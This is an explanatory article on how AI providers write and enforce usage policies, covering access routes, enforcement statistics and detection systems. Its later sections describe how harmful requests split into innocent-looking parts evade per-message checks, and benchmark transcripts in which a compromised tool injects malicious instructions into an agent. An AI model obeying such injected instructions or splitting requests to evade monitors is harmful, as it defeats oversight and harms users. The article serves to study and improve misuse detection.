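# How consistently AI developers enforce their own acceptable use policies

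## What acceptable use policies say and whom they bind

An acceptable use policy, which some companies call a usage policy, is the part of an AI company's terms that says what people may not use its models for. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok) all publish one. Many of the prohibitions overlap, including those on terrorism, hacking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Each provider, meaning a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it, writes its own policy, looks for violations, decides whether one has happened and chooses what to do about it.

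Governments have mostly left enforcement to providers. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 survey from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Klyman pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. The voluntary commitments that leading companies gave the White House did not require enforcement either. China went further in 2023 and required providers to act against illegal use with warnings, limits on functions or suspension.

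### Rules for people and rules for models

An acceptable use policy governs what users do. Klyman separates it from a "model behavior policy", which governs what the model does. Many developers, for instance, train their models to be polite without forbidding anyone to produce rude text. A developer implements a model behavior policy by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by checking its answers with a classifier, a program that scores text, images or behaviour for signs of a violation.

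A refusal does not establish that a user has broken the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user can also break the rules without being refused, for example by getting a model to write a convincing phishing page. Counting refusals therefore reveals how cautious a model is, but little about how its provider treats people who misuse it.

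The policy binds people because the provider writes it into a contract, either terms of service or, for a downloadable model, a licence. Anthropic has separate terms for individuals and businesses, but a single usage policy applies to both. The contracts also contain rules unrelated to harmful content. In its consumer terms, for example, Anthropic forbids people to share a login.

Some usage rules also restrict access by region. Anyone who gets or gives access in breach of Anthropic's separate Supported Regions Policy also breaks its usage policy. xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, has a narrower rule. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bars customers from offering the service in regions where the company does not offer it. Someone who wanted homework help in an unsupported country and someone who wrote ransomware can both lose their accounts, and a published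 total of bans may not separate the two.

### Violence, cyber abuse and sexual images of real people

The current rules differ more than their headings suggest, even on three matters that nearly everyone agrees a provider should police. The table compares Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's rules with those in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Provider | Violence | Cyber abuse | Sexual images of real people |
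|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence"; no threats or intimidation | No breach or destruction of another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | No "non-consensual intimate content" |
| Anthropic | No facilitating or promoting violence against people, groups, animals or property; no glorifying of gore | Eight separate prohibitions, from unauthorised hunting for vulnerabilities to malware; an exemption for work the system's owner has authorised | No creating, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, and no building of tools to make them; no sexually explicit content at all |
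| Google | No content that facilitates violence, incitement, violent extremism or terrorism | No content that facilitates spam, phishing, malware or disruption of services | No facilitating of non-consensual intimate imagery; no sexually explicit content |
| SpaceXSI | No "critically harming human life" or promoting it; no destruction of property | No hacking, espionage or phishing | No "undressing or nudifying real persons"; no pornographic likenesses |

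The policies treat obvious cases alike but differ on borderline ones, such as a security tester hired by a bank to break into the bank's network. Anthropic's policy explicitly exempts this work. OpenAI's wording, "malicious or abusive", probably allows it. SpaceXSI bans "hacking" without qualification, so somebody at the company has to decide whether hacking with permission counts.

The policies also differ on adults who want explicit pictures of themselves. OpenAI's rule depends on consent, which these people have given. Anthropic and Google ban explicit content even with consent, though Google reserves the right to make exceptions for artistic and other purposes. SpaceXSI lists undressing real people among violations of privacy and publicity rights but doesn't mention consent, so its rule could be read as allowing or banning these pictures. SpaceXSI's rule on violence includes the unusual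 qualifier "critically", which makes it unclear whether the rule covers a threatened beating. The general heading, "Do not harm people or property", would probably cover it, but the wording leaves the company some discretion.

Short rules leave more of the decision to internal guidance that users never see, though this doesn't necessarily make them worse. Two reviewers can then read the same rule differently without either departing from the text. Because providers word their rules differently, a ban can be correct at one provider and wrong at another for the same conduct, so the fair way to judge a provider is against its own wording.

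Meta's best-known policy, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, differs in that it comes with a model that people download. Its list of illegal activities begins with "violence or terrorism", followed by the exploitation of children. Klyman found in 2024 that Meta prohibited sexual content related to prostitution or sexual violence, while some other developers of downloadable models had broader bans.

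### Four ways of reaching a model

How much a provider can do about a violation depends on how the user got to the model.

The simplest way to use a model is through the provider's own app, where someone talking to ChatGPT or Claude has a consumer account. The provider manages that account, receives the conversation and can block the person.

Businesses and developers mostly use the API, an interface through which their own software calls the model. The business is then the API customer, and the people using its product are end users, whom the provider may be unable to identify. Anthropic still applies its policy to end users. Google applies its prohibited use policy to the Gemini API, and its *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of API traffic, followed by manual review if a project keeps looking suspicious. A project is a customer's piece of software, which thousands of people may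 use. The provider can cut off the whole customer or press the customer to deal with the one user responsible. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools to help them deal with such users.

In cloud resale, another company stands between the provider and the customer, and contracts bind the customer to the provider's rules. In terms that the reseller Carahsoft publishes, Anthropic requires the customer and its users to follow the usage policy. xAI holds customers to its policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so they agree in advance to future changes. The data company Databricks has reproduced OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its own documentation, in a version OpenAI has since replaced. Klyman could not establish how far private agreements between developers and their distributors alter the public rules. The reseller can act against its own customers, and the provider can act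 against the reseller or the customer if it learns enough about what happened.

Downloadable weights are the hard case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. People who take Llama 4 promise that they "will not use, or allow others to use" it for prohibited purposes. After that Meta has no account to close and no conversation to read. What Meta offers is an email address for reporting violations. The remaining remedy is to enforce the licence, and Klyman noted that the legality of doing so was untested for one well-known family of such licences, and that few people would be paid to try. He still thought the restrictions had some use, since most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule that nobody polices. (Meta now also offers an API of its own, where it can cut customers off as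 the other providers do.)

### What the 2024 survey found

Klyman's survey covered 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. The 2024 paper version of *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counted 127 distinct restrictions across their policies. Some developers wrote long lists of restrictions. Stability AI, which makes image generators, had more than 45 items, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had little beyond bans on harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people. Only some developers explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, and only four explicitly prohibited content about eating disorders.

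Klyman cites enforcement figures from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers scored ten leading developers on what they made public. All ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Later editions of the index have scored the companies again, so these figures show only where developers stood in 2023. They also measure disclosure rather than consistency, since a developer could have enforced its policy evenly without telling anyone.

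### The rules keep changing

Anthropic revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), dated October 8, describes most of the changes as clarifications, and the revised *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12. The addition that got the attention was a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic told reporters the ban would apply only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", so users may still swear at Claude over a botched answer.

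*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reported that Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude is enforced mainly by Claude ending the conversation, and that the rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. But a general clause in the same policy allows Anthropic to warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, and nothing in the wording exempts this rule from that clause. Outsiders cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic ever bans anyone for cruelty to Claude.

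The same revision also loosened some rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The policy prohibited all such targeting through November 11 but may have allowed it from the next day.

Anthropic has also lowered its stated threshold for acting. In June 2024 its *Usage Policy* provided for sanctions "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. The current wording is "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. Anthropic may well have acted on suspicion in 2024 too, but its terms now allow it to ban users without proof.

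OpenAI's current policy took effect on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer limits on using its models to train competing ones, clearer protections for children and teenagers, and approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. The policy also now requires prior approval for intermediaries, meaning services that let third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. An app does not need this approval merely because it contains an OpenAI model.

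OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that nobody could build a tweet generator. Until November 2022, developers had to register their applications. OpenAI then dropped registration and said it would instead monitor for violations by automated and manual means. For most customers, this moved enforcement from checks before use to detection afterwards. The 2026 rule brings back advance checks for one kind of customer.

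All this makes it hard to compare a provider's enforcement over time. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts in the quarter before a rule change and 1,300 in the quarter after. If 300 of the later bans rest on a new clause, the provider may be enforcing the old rules exactly as it did before. If none do, it may have become stricter, misuse may have grown, or detection may have improved. To choose between these explanations, an outsider needs the number of bans under each rule and the version of the policy in force on the day of the conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all link to previous versions of their policies, but those don't show how many bans fall under each rule.

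New wording does not always mean a new rule. Google rewrote its policy in December 2024 and announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement. A provider that calls a change a clarification is claiming that the conduct was always forbidden, but its reviewers may well start acting on that conduct only after the new wording appears.

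On November 8, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI's new policy took effect, users began reporting a wave of bans. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title roughly means "Breaking: OpenAI starts banning accounts en masse", collected their complaints. Many came from people who had resold or shared access, and some from people who said they had done neither. The report listed several possible causes, including the coming policy, a crackdown on resale and new limits on how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card. OpenAI had made no public statement. It may have been enforcing old rules more strictly or acting early on new ones, and the users' reports aren't enough to tell which.

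Enforcement usually follows similar steps. The provider writes a rule and may make exceptions for particular customers. Software, a reviewer or an outside complainant then flags a conversation or account as a possible violation. The provider decides whether the user broke the rule and chooses a sanction, from a warning to a ban. In grave cases, it also refers the matter to the police or another authority. It tries to stop banned users from returning through other accounts. Users can appeal, and the provider overturns the ban if it agrees that it was wrong.

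## What consistent enforcement means and how to measure it

Enforcement is consistent when two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances face about the same chance of detection and, if detected, about the same sanction. Comparing only sanctions can miss inconsistent detection. For example, a provider that searches for phishing in English but not in Portuguese is badly inconsistent even if it bans every phisher it finds on identical terms.

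A provider can enforce its policies consistently without being strict or accurate. If it lets nearly everything pass for everyone, it treats users equally, even though people may be harmed by the scams it allows. A classifier that flags every chemistry teacher as a bomb-maker is consistent in that it makes the same mistake each time. In practice, inaccuracy does tend to produce inconsistency, because errors seldom fall evenly across users. This classifier would get chemistry teachers banned but not history teachers, even if neither had broken the rules.

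### Five comparisons

The simplest test of consistency between users is to look for similar cases with different outcomes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) did this for the social network Bluesky, whose posts and moderation labels are public. The study used 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled although they closely resembled posts it had labelled. Human annotators judged 34.6% of them unsafe under Bluesky's own categories. This figure isn't Bluesky's overall miss rate, because the researchers chose only unlabelled posts.

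Wording alone can also change a decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies how much a single deployed model's decisions change when researchers reword a case without changing its meaning, reorder the options or run it again. It measures this arbitrariness on the same scale as differences between groups of speakers. This is sensible because a gap between two groups means little if the model's decisions on the same case differ just as often.

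**Between access routes.** Asking Claude for ransomware is the same act whether someone uses Anthropic's own app or another company's product. Anthropic may know much less about the person using the other company's product, so enforcement is likely to differ widely between the two.

**Between languages and countries.** How well reviewers and classifiers understand what they read varies by community as well as by language. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the people they target have adopted for their own use. The models did best on a slur whose reclaimed use is widespread in dominant groups and worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The models also varied so much that, in the researchers' view, a platform could not get consistent treatment just by switching models.

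**Between rules.** This comparison is between the effort a provider puts into enforcing a rule and the importance it claims for that rule, since spam and bomb-making don't warrant the same sanction. Some rules in a long policy may rarely be applied. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 4 all 177 rules they had assembled for Bluesky and asked it to justify its decisions on 1,000 moderated posts, it never cited half of them, though many of those rules may not have been relevant to any of the posts.

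Enforcement is consistent over time if conduct that led to a ban in March also leads to one in September, provided the rule hasn't changed. Software makes this harder to check, because a provider can replace a classifier without changing its written policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes over time and large differences between systems from one company. On the same social topics, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while OpenAI's separate moderation classifier flagged 2.4% of responses. These are refusals and flags rather than bans, but a provider that relies on such systems to find violators will enforce its rules less consistently when the systems change.

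### Prevalence, recall and precision

Three ratios describe how well a provider finds violations:

- Prevalence = accounts that break a rule ÷ all accounts
- Recall = violating accounts that the provider catches ÷ all violating accounts
- Precision = violating accounts that the provider catches ÷ all accounts that it flags or bans

The same ratios work for conversations or messages, but the unit changes the answer. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Those people had broken no rule. The figures do show that a provider can estimate how common something rare is in private chats.)

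When few accounts break a rule, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more innocent accounts than violators. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 99.9 million accounts. It therefore flags 90,000 accounts correctly and 499,500 wrongly, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts broke the rule.

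So the provider adds human reviewers. Suppose they uphold 90% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the wrong ones, and the provider bans everyone whose flag is upheld.

| Stage | Violators | Innocent accounts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | | |
| After the classifier | 90,000 | 499,500 | 15% | 90% |
| After human review | 81,000 | 24,975 | 76% | 81% |

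Review has greatly improved precision but lowered recall by nine points. Almost one in four banned accounts is still innocent, even though the provider bans only one in 4,000 innocent accounts. The provider and its critics will each cite the figure that supports their case.

A provider can increase precision by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but this lowers recall. OpenAI described the same trade-off in detecting mental health emergencies and compared it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Providers can differ widely in how they balance the two. Majumdar and colleagues tested 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky's deployed system flagged no safe posts but missed about seven in eight unsafe ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%. Google's Gemini 3.5, which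 the researchers gave detailed rules, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%. These numbers are rough because the sample had only 27 unsafe posts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Why a ban total hides a gap

Suppose 80 million of the 100 million accounts belong to consumers and 20 million to API customers, with 0.1% violators in each group. Provider A catches 81% of violators among consumers but only 40% among API customers. Provider B catches 72.8% in both groups. Both ban innocent accounts at the rate from the example above.

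| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, consumer accounts | 81% | 72.8% |
| Recall, API customers | 40% | 72.8% |
| Correct bans, consumer accounts | 64,800 | 58,240 |
| Correct bans, API customers | 8,000 | 14,560 |
| Wrong bans | 24,975 | 24,975 |
| Total bans | 97,775 | 97,775 |

Each provider announces 97,775 bans. At provider A, a violator who moves from the app to the API is half as likely to be banned, but the total doesn't show this.

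Splitting the total by access route would help, but not enough. Provider A would report that it banned 0.106% of consumer accounts and 0.065% of API customers, and it could attribute the difference to API customers being businesses that behave better. That may be right. If only 0.05% of API customers broke the rules and provider A caught 81% of them, it would report almost exactly the same numbers. Readers would need an estimate of prevalence in each group to tell whether API customers break the rules less often or are caught less often.

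Precision can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a provider has a recall of 81% and bans one in 4,000 innocent accounts in each of two countries. If 0.1% of accounts break the rule in the first country and 0.02% in the second, precision is 76% in the first and 39% in the second. Banned users in the second country are much more likely to be innocent, which is a good reason to give them a quick appeal, but the provider hasn't treated anyone differently. A test for equal treatment should compare recall and the chance that an innocent user gets banned. Precision is more useful for judging how far to trust a particular ban.

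### How social networks estimate prevalence

Recall is hard to measure because a provider can't count the violations it missed by looking at the ones it caught. Social networks have faced the same problem. Facebook (2021) said it found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but conceded that this rate did not show what the company was missing, and called prevalence its most important metric instead.

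The method is to draw a random sample and have someone check all of it. Meta's *Prevalence* describes sampling views of posts, labelling each post as violating or not, and dividing. A result might be that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of adult nudity, a range that expresses 95% confidence. Meta may have two people label a post, with a third to break ties. For very rare violations such as terrorist propaganda it often finds too few cases to give an estimate and publishes only an upper limit. (Rare events need big samples. OpenAI, in work on its models' own misbehaviour, put the rate at which 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of turning up one case at roughly 0.003%.)

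Sampling has become much cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a fresh sample of posts every day. The system picks suspicious posts more often and corrects for this afterwards, so that a post with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, oversampling suspicious posts raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest can also break down the same sample by country, so it can compare countries without drawing another.

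Pinterest keeps the labelling model separate from the classifiers that enforce its rules. If a provider labelled its sample with the classifier it uses for enforcement, the labels would leave out every violation the classifier missed, and recall would look perfect.

Labelling errors can still swamp a rare violation. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

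Here r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f is the share of innocent items that it wrongly labels. If the classifier from the earlier example does the labelling, it flags 589,500 of 100 million accounts, so measured prevalence is 0.59%, nearly six times the true figure. With r at 90% and f at 0.5%, the formula gives the correct 0.1%. But if the provider slightly misjudges its labeller and puts f at 0.55%, the formula gives 0.044%, less than half the true figure. At these rates, the accuracy of a prevalence figure depends on the human checks used to estimate r and f. Pinterest itself mostly monitors the two error rates over time and leaves the headline figure uncorrected.

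Meta's methods only partly carry over to AI providers. Meta counts views because a post can reach a million people, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually has one reader. Its measure of fake accounts as a share of monthly active accounts is a closer model. Meta's prevalence figures for posts also leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, and private conversations are most of what an AI provider has. To measure prevalence there, a person or a program has to go through a random sample of chats, nearly all of them innocent, which is a real intrusion on privacy. The alternative is to count user reports, but a fraudster won't report his own chat. Reports work poorly even on social networks. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports, and they note that people don't report content they were looking for.

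### Do two reviewers reach the same answer?

A provider can have excellent recall even if its decisions on borderline cases depend on which reviewer gets them. To check for this, it can have two reviewers judge the same cases independently and compare their decisions.

The raw percentage on which they agree flatters them, since two people who nearly always answer "no violation" will agree nearly always, whether or not they have read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

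κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 flagged accounts and each find 150 violations, but only 90 accounts are on both lists. Both clear 790 accounts, so they agree on 880 cases, or 88%. By chance, they would both say "violation" in 0.15 × 0.15 of cases and both say "no violation" in 0.85 × 0.85, for a total of 74.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.53. Of the 150 people the first reviewer would ban, the second would clear 60.

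How high kappa should be is partly subjective. On a common scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a paper on laboratory testing, reports that the statistician McHugh found such labels too generous where errors do real damage and proposed calling 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate". The stricter scale is probably appropriate when an enforcement error could make someone lose an account their business depends on.

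Majumdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators on 4,000 Bluesky posts, so good agreement on a complicated policy is possible. However, the annotators were co-authors who knew the policy well, and about 30% of the posts were unsafe, a mix that makes a high kappa easier to reach. The moderation models in *Policy Over Purpose* scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on reclaimed slurs. OpenAI reported that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time, even though they were specialists working in their own field. Those percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If the clinicians had approved about half of the answers, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

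Kappa can be low even when reviewers almost always agree, if nearly every case has the same answer. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a form used in health care, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.027. The answers varied so little that chance alone would have produced nearly the same agreement. The same problem would arise if reviewers read randomly chosen accounts, because almost all of them would be innocent. A provider should therefore test its reviewers on a mix with plenty of violations and borderline cases, and publish the raw agreement and the mix alongside kappa. Even then, reviewers who agree may all be wrong because they are following the same bad instructions.

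In the Bluesky study, giving models detailed rules instead of just category names roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought their decisions closer to the annotators'.

### Uniform rules or discretion

Lawmakers have asked for both. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services where users see each other's content to apply their terms on illegal content "consistently", but section 10, which contains the duty, doesn't define the word. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires online services to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". When platforms decide whether to suspend someone who keeps posting illegal content, they must judge each case individually and consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. Both laws are aimed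 more at social networks than at private chats with a model, but the same disagreement applies to those chats.

The argument for uniform rules is that users can predict how they will be treated and outsiders can check whether they were treated that way. A reviewer with no latitude can't be more lenient with a big customer or harsher with someone whose English is clumsy. The argument is stronger at scale, because a quirk in one classifier affects everyone at once, while a moderator's odd opinions affect only the accounts they review.

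However, a rule that ignores context is also inconsistent, because it treats unlike cases alike. A word filter that punishes a slur in the same way whoever uses it also punishes the people the slur was meant to hurt. The same request for a threatening letter may come from a novelist or a stalker. Fixed criteria also show people which details to leave out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company keeps its criteria for police referrals flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT.

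Case-by-case judgement seems right for violence, where someone may die if a case is missed. It is harder to accept as a general defence, since a provider could call any lapse a judgement call. But discretion can still be consistent if the provider weighs context, intent and severity in the same way for everyone. Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, gives a partial check. If several reviewers given the same file mostly reach the same answer, they are applying some shared standard; otherwise, the outcome depends on which reviewer handles the case.

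A difference in treatment is justified when it rests on a fact relevant to the rule's purpose, and when the provider has evidence of that fact and would give it the same weight for anyone else. Under this test, a provider can give more latitude to a security tester who has written permission from the bank being tested, impose a heavier sanction for a third offence, or apply a stricter rule in a country whose law requires it. It can't treat users differently because of the price of their subscription or the press attention their case has attracted.

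Technical limits are harder to judge. A provider that can't identify an API customer's end users will catch fewer of those who break its rules, but their conduct is no less harmful. The provider should acknowledge the gap and say how much money it would take to close, or how much privacy other people would lose.

### The Santa Clara Principles

The best-known standard for disclosing how platforms enforce their rules comes from social media. A group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics drew up *The Santa Clara Principles* in 2018 on how platforms should moderate what users post. A larger coalition, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, rewrote them in 2020 and 2021 after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals. Twelve major companies have endorsed the principles since 2018, including Google and Meta, which now also provide AI models.

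Under the current version, companies should publish the number of accounts they suspend, broken down by country and by the rule broken, and the number of appeals that succeed and fail. They should report separately on appeals in cases that automated systems first flagged, and on accounts they restored without an appeal after noticing their own mistake. They should also report how accurate their automated systems are, and how that accuracy varies over time and between languages. Ideally, they should publish all of this every quarter in a machine-readable format.

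A company should tell suspended users which clause they broke and how it detected the violation, and should let them appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision. Enforcement should not leave anyone worse off because of their language, country or region.

Those requirements cover most of the comparisons between languages, countries, rules and periods. The principles don't mention access routes, which is unsurprising for a document about social networks. More seriously, they omit prevalence, so a company could publish every number on the list and readers still couldn't work out how many violations it misses. The principles also state that they were not written as a template for regulation, and endorsing them doesn't bind a company to anything.

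### The numbers to ask for

Stanford's index of AI developers has moved some way in this direction. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks whether a developer discloses how it enforces its policy, any statistics on enforcement, and differences in policy between regions. Someone who wants to judge consistency needs to be more specific about the statistics:

- prevalence for each major rule, from a random sample that the enforcement classifier did not label, with the margin of error
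- recall for consumer accounts and for API customers, and for the main languages and countries
- the share of innocent accounts that the provider bans, broken down in the same way, and the precision of its bans
- agreement between reviewers, as kappa and as a raw percentage, with the mix of cases they reviewed
- the sanctions given for comparable violations, with first and repeat offences kept apart
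- appeals and overturned bans, by rule and by whether software or a person raised the flag
- the dates on which the policy, the classifiers or the reviewers' instructions changed

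## How providers detect violations by consumer and API users

Providers detect violations in stages. Automated checks run on most traffic, slower and more expensive tools examine what those checks flag, and trained staff read the small share that remains. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its automated tools. Its reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and consider how the user has behaved over time. Each tool misses violations that another would catch, so the share of violations a provider detects depends on which tools it uses and whose traffic it runs them on.

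### Checks on each message

Hash-matching is the simplest check. Software turns an uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes from images already known to show child sexual abuse. A match is strong evidence and needs little interpretation, but the check misses images that aren't yet in the database. Blocklists of known terms or web addresses have the same weakness. OpenAI (2025) looks for child sexual abuse material using blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation.

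Even this check may not cover every access route. OpenAI scans images that API customers submit and keeps any suspected abuse image for manual review, regardless of its storage agreement with the customer. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes hash-matching only on Anthropic's "first-party products", so it is unclear whether images that reach Claude through a cloud company are also checked.

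Classifiers can recognise violations that aren't on any list. Anthropic uses versions of Claude instructed or trained to look for particular violations, and it can run several on the same conversation, each for a different harm. Input classifiers score the user's request, and output classifiers score the model's answer. A provider needs both, because a harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous answer and an alarming request may produce nothing useful. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer with added instructions, stop the answer, or investigate the account.

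A classifier's score shows that a text resembles a violation, but it's often not enough to determine whether it is one. A question about how a piece of malware works may come from the person who wrote it or the person cleaning it up. Providers therefore have a more capable model read the flagged text. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has a language model review a sample of flagged prompts and answers by default. If that model can't classify a complicated case with enough confidence, an employee may review it. These reviews can correct false alarms, but they can't catch violations the classifiers missed.

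### How often classifiers are wrong

Many published error rates come from tests rather than live traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of catching people who use a model for hacking. In the first, a second language model, Kimi K3, read the text. The second used a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each piece of text. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

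The probe also slowed the model's output by only 0.6%, with 64 people using the model at once and one extra graphics processor for the probe. Having a second model read every step instead adds cost and delay, which tempts a provider to check only some of its traffic.

A 5% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for automatic bans, though it may be acceptable for choosing which sessions to review more closely. The recall figure could also differ in practice, because the researchers' data came from automated attacks and outside vendors, and real attackers may behave differently.

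Anthropic has partly explained how it sets its thresholds for new models. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It acknowledged that this would send many legitimate questions to a less capable model, but accepted the false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but said its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models. A harmless question can therefore pass on one Claude model and trigger a classifier on another, under the same usage policy. If Anthropic counted every such block towards a sanction, it would treat users differently depending on which model they chose. Under its policy, a block alone doesn't indicate a violation, but outsiders can't check how much weight its reviewers give to blocks.

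### Violations that show only across conversations

Some violations consist of messages that are all acceptable on their own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, these questions may point to a planned attack.

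Simple arithmetic shows why the combination is more informative. Suppose that each month 1% of innocent accounts ask about software weaknesses, 1% about remote access and 1% about what security tools can detect. A system that flagged any of these questions would flag about 3% of innocent accounts. If the questions were unrelated, only one innocent account in a million would ask all three. The real share is higher because security professionals ask all three as part of their job, so someone still has to read the flagged conversations, but there are far fewer of them.

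A system may also recognise such a pattern too late to prevent the harm, although a late alarm can still justify a ban. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts, some of which contained a harmful request split into innocent-looking parts. The researchers' own monitors, which focus on what the AI agent does, had an AUC of 0.95 on these split requests. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

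The benchmark also includes transcripts in which a compromised tool, not the user, gave the agent a malicious instruction. Monitors that analysed the content of the conversation performed close to chance on these, with an AUC of 0.52, while those that analysed the agent's actions reached 0.99. But detecting a harmful action doesn't establish who was responsible for it, so a provider that acted on the detection alone could ban a user who was the victim of the attack.

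### Clio and hierarchical summarization

Anthropic has described two systems that analyze multiple conversations together. The first, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), groups similar conversations from many accounts. A model first describes what each conversation is about, leaving out private details. Software turns these descriptions into numbers that reflect their meaning and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together. A model then titles and summarizes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category and narrow down to a suspicious one.

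In the researchers' tests, Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The accuracy figure measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how many violations it finds.

Clio is especially useful for finding coordinated abuse. In one case, it grouped conversations from many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Clio also found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several reselling access to Claude. Simple text-matching would have missed some of these cases because the wording varied.

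Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers against real chats. Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and the researchers compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations, but differed clearly on some kinds of conversation. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group that sought an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

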